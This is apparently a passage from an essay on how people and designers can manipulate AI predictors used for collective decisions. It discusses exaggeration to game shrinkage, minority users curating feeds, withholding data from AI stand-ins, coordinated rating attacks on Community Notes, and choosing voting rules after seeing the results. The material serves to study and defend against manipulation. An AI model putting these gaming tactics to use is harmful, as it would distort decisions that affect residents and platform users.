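Eliaz and Spiegler remark that users still do best by being honest if the program shrinks all its estimated effects but never ignores any. That is true for one yes-or-no characteristic, but their own condition for honesty fails with two. Suppose one characteristic adds 1 song, another adds 10, and the program shrinks both effects to 0.6 of their size. A user with only the second wants 4.5 songs more than average and gets 2.7 more. Claiming the first as well raises this to 3.3, which is closer to 4.5, so shrinking rewards exaggeration here too.

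Honesty is safe under some conditions. Eliaz and Spiegler found that users have no reason to lie if they have no idea whether each characteristic raises or lowers the ideal number. In *Should Humans Lie to Machines?*, Caner and Eliaz (2024) identified conditions that make honesty optimal in very large samples under Lasso, a popular method that shrinks estimated effects and drops small ones. Where honesty isn't optimal, Eliaz and Spiegler expect an opening for firms to sell advice on gaming the predictor, as search engine optimisers do for websites. None of this work tests whether real users notice when they could gain by lying.

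### Minorities who have to look typical

On recommendation platforms, people with minority tastes may have to exaggerate them to get what they want. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed TikTok users, nearly 60 percent of whom said they deliberately curate their feeds. They then modelled a platform that has the same goals as its users, watches what they play during a trial period, and then recommends one type of content.

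In the main example, the majority and the minority both enjoy mainstream content, but each group also has its own type of content. Majority users behave naturally. Minority users, who care twice as much about future recommendations as about the trial period, skip all mainstream content even though they like it, because playing it could make the platform mistake them for majority users.

Haupt and colleagues also have minority users play every niche item, including ones they dislike. This gains them nothing under the example's recommendation rule, because the platform already classifies anyone who avoids all other content as a minority user. It would help if the platform required at least one niche play for that classification. Some survey respondents described this habit.

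These distortions also harm members of the minority who behave naturally. If the platform learns to associate the group with exaggerated behaviour, it is less likely to identify them as members.

Some systems create the opposite incentive. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) simulated minority users who liked a niche topic and a popular one equally. More than 99 percent of their recommendations came from the niche topic, although about 45 percent would have matched their tastes. Such users might get a better mix by hiding some of their interest in the niche. The systems that Fedorova and colleagues studied can err the other way, by offering minority users only what the majority likes. People therefore need to know what kind of error a system makes before they can correct for it.

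Haupt and colleagues suggest that the platform could give minorities more weight than their share of the data, promise to ignore plays of mainstream content, or choose trial items that reveal tastes more clearly. A council could similarly promise to ignore behaviour that almost all residents share, but the promise would work only if residents believed it.

### Revealing less

People can also influence a predictor by giving it less information. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* models two people, Alice and Bob, whose AI stand-ins make a joint decision. Each person m has a preference θₘ, a number on a scale, and chooses how much information αₘ to reveal, from 0 to 1. The stand-in's expected estimate of that preference is

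E[θ′ₘ] = λ(αₘ)θₘ + [1 − λ(αₘ)]μ,

where μ is what the AI assumes about a typical person, and the weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. This is the same pull towards the average as before, except that people now choose how strong it is. The decision is the average of the two estimates:

θ_T = (E[θ′_A] + E[θ′_B]) / 2.

Each person's loss is the squared distance between the decision and their own preference, plus the burden c(αₘ) of revealing information:

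Lₘ = (θₘ − θ_T)² + c(αₘ).

This burden grows at an increasing rate as people reveal more, and it is infinite for anyone who reveals everything, so nobody does. People whose preferences are close to μ may reveal nothing.

For example, suppose the AI assumes that a typical person is at 0, and we use the functions from the paper's simulations, λ(α) = α and c(α) = −ln(1 − α).

| | Opposed: Alice at 3, Bob at −3 | Agreed: both at 3 |
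|---|---|---|
| Share of information each reveals | 89% | 67% |
| Burden on each | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Decision | 0 | 2 |
| Decision if both revealed everything | 0 | 3 |

When Alice and Bob disagree, each reveals more to stop the other from pulling the decision away. Their efforts cancel out, and the decision is the exact midpoint between their preferences, the same as if neither had revealed anything. When they agree, each relies partly on the other's information, so the decision is too close to the typical person's preference and neither gets what they both want.

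Elections have free-riding too, since people may stay at home and hope that like-minded voters turn out. Those non-voters aren't counted, but if someone tells their AI stand-in nothing, it still represents them by assuming they have typical preferences. Silence therefore gives more influence to the AI's initial assumption and to whoever shaped it.

The model lets people withhold information but not lie. If Alice could lie and expected an estimate of −3 for Bob, she would want her stand-in to put her at 9 to bring the average to 3. The predictions about withholding are also untested on real people.

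The obvious remedy is to make it easier for people to reveal information, perhaps by asking a few well-chosen questions. People could also vote directly. In the example, direct voting is better for Alice and Bob if its burden on each of them is below about 2.1 when they agree, or 2.2 when they disagree.

### Speaking for the silent

When people supply no data, the council may predict their votes from other people's data, as it did when one surveyed driver's answer determined 160 predicted votes. If a council predicts the votes of 1,000 silent residents using only data from 50 active ones, each active resident shapes 20 predicted votes on average, as well as their own.

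This makes manipulation more tempting. If 1,050 people voted independently and each was equally likely to favour either of two options, one voter would have about a 2.5 percent chance of deciding the result. If each active resident controlled exactly 21 of those votes, the chance would be about 11 percent, the same as in an election with 50 voters. Influence is also likely to be uneven, because the council may have to predict many silent people's preferences from a single active resident with unusual habits.

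The council could choose the 50 by lot. Each of the 1,050 residents would then have a one-in-21 chance of controlling 21 votes, or one vote on average. That is fairer than relying on volunteers, but those chosen would still have more reason to misreport than ordinary voters. Opinion polls have the same problem when officials act on them. The usual remedy is a larger sample, but a predictor's main attraction is that it needs less data from each person, or data from fewer people.

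Participants can also influence future decisions. *Incentives in Two-sided Matching Markets with Prediction-enhanced Preference-formation* (2021) models students who use predictions of how well they would do at each school to decide which ones they prefer. A matching procedure assigns them to schools, and their results, such as test scores, help to train the predictions for next year's students. Because schools take part every year, a school might favour applicants who will raise its average results and so make it more attractive to later applicants. It would have this incentive even if this year's students reported their preferences honestly.

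### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, provides a real example of influence through pooled data. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. The system is meant to show a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To judge this, it infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings. Its core algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

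r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generous the user is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the user's inferred viewpoint by the note's. If only one side likes a note, this term accounts for most of the support, and iₙ stays low. If both sides like it, the viewpoints can't explain the ratings, so iₙ rises. A note generally needs an iₙ above 0.40 to appear.

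A rating therefore both judges a note and helps determine the rater's inferred viewpoint, which affects how the algorithm interprets that person's other ratings. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) investigated whether coordinated accounts could use this to create a false appearance of agreement between opposing sides. In simulations with real data from X, fewer than ten additional ratings could have pushed up to 10.7 percent of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They also found that a "Not Helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score.

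The figure probably overstates the risk to the full system, because the simulations covered only the core algorithm, without X's other protections, such as detection of groups that rate together. Several team members work on Community Notes, and they report that X has since added defences against this kind of manipulation. The team could study the problem because X publishes its code and ratings, though this openness could also help manipulators.

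Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. When about 12 percent of raters consistently marked down notes they considered helpful, even without coordinating, the algorithm published only a few notes, all of them unhelpful.

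X's algorithm filters out people whose ratings often conflict with the consensus. This worked well when bad raters were moderately common, but once they made up more than roughly 12 percent of raters, they shifted the consensus itself, and the filter no longer flagged them as outliers. Proposals to discard ballots that don't fit a voter's predicted preferences have the same weakness, since manipulated data can change which ballots count as normal.

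Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm left more than 40 percent of helpful notes unpublished in the large simulated datasets, so manipulation was only part of the problem. Twelve percent of raters is about 1,290 people, far more than the handful of accounts in the other study. But in an ordinary majority vote, a group that size could not defeat a proposal that everyone else supported.

### Choosing a method after seeing the result

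Designers, like the people who supply data, can influence the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers AI systems that are supposed to follow a society's combined values. Someone has to decide who counts, how to measure what they value, and how to combine the results. Baum points out that those combined values can't settle these questions, because the answers determine what the combined values are.

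| Decision | Baum's example of manipulation | Possible version with a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Include only allies | Leave out people with few digital records |
| How to measure their values | Ask loaded questions | Choose records that favour one option |
| How to combine them | Gerrymander | Choose how strongly to pull estimates towards the average |

Designers can steer the result without choosing an obviously unfair method. Several methods may be ethically defensible, and Baum warns that a designer could choose the one likely to produce the result they want. Politicians already do something similar when they redraw electoral districts.

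Prediction makes it easier for a designer to choose a method for the result it gives, because the designer may have the data before choosing. In an election, officials who choose the rule beforehand can only guess how people will vote. The council could run several versions of its predictor on the same records and see which option each one selects. If the predictor correctly ranked the nine residents' preferences, plurality would choose the park and the Borda count would choose the library. A council that wanted a library could then adopt the Borda count and claim that it had always considered that rule fairer.

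The best safeguard would be for the council to commit to a predictor and a voting rule before it looked at the records, ideally before it knew what the decision would be about. Independent auditors could then check that it had used them. This would stop the council from choosing a method because of its result, though the original choice could still be unfair.

Outsiders can also interfere by hacking the system, tricking its designers into changing it, or feeding it inputs that cause errors, as in the text-based attacks described earlier. Baum's evidence for the wider set of risks comes mostly from elections and political history, since few AI systems of this kind exist outside research yet.

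### Changing what people do or what they want

Outsiders can also change the data without asking anyone to misreport. Suppose a library supporter buys coffee for anyone who borrows a book. The ninth resident comes for the coffee and borrows 13 extra books over three months. As in the earlier example, that is enough for the predictor to conclude that this resident ranks the library first, and the library wins 5–4.

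The ninth resident has not manipulated anything, because the decision about the plot had no effect on their behaviour. Their preferences have not changed either, and they would still rank the car park first on a ballot. Distortion costs also provide less protection here, because the library supporter pays for the change and the resident gets free coffee. The supporter could influence many residents' records this way, and those residents might never know that the council was using their records.

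The visits might also lead the resident to come to prefer a library. The new prediction would then be correct, but the supporter would still have changed the result. This isn't manipulation in the sense used in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which takes people's preferences as given. Baum would call it manipulation because his definition includes any action that changes a society's combined values in a direction the actor wants. It covers propaganda and forced assimilation, but also teaching and honest persuasion, which he considers valuable.

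Election campaigns also try to change people's minds, but they have to affect how people vote. A campaign aimed at a predictor only has to affect the behaviour that the predictor measures. Free coffee would do little to change a resident's vote unless it also changed their mind.

Baum suggests three tests for distinguishing good influence from bad. The first is whether existing democratic decisions, such as laws, permit the influence. The second is whether it improves or worsens how the system includes people and measures or combines their values. The third is whether it is right on some independent ethical view. A public lecture on the benefits of libraries would probably pass all three. The free coffee may be legal and kind, but it makes book loans a worse measure of what residents want.

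No single test for manipulation is enough. Baum's most extreme example is killing people who hold opposing values. A system that counts only living people would then measure the survivors' values, and nothing in its rules for measuring or combining those values would flag the killings. The objection has to come from law or ethics. Baum therefore argues that designers need a separate ethical standard for manipulation, and suggests that they could also limit which decisions an AI system bases on people's combined values.
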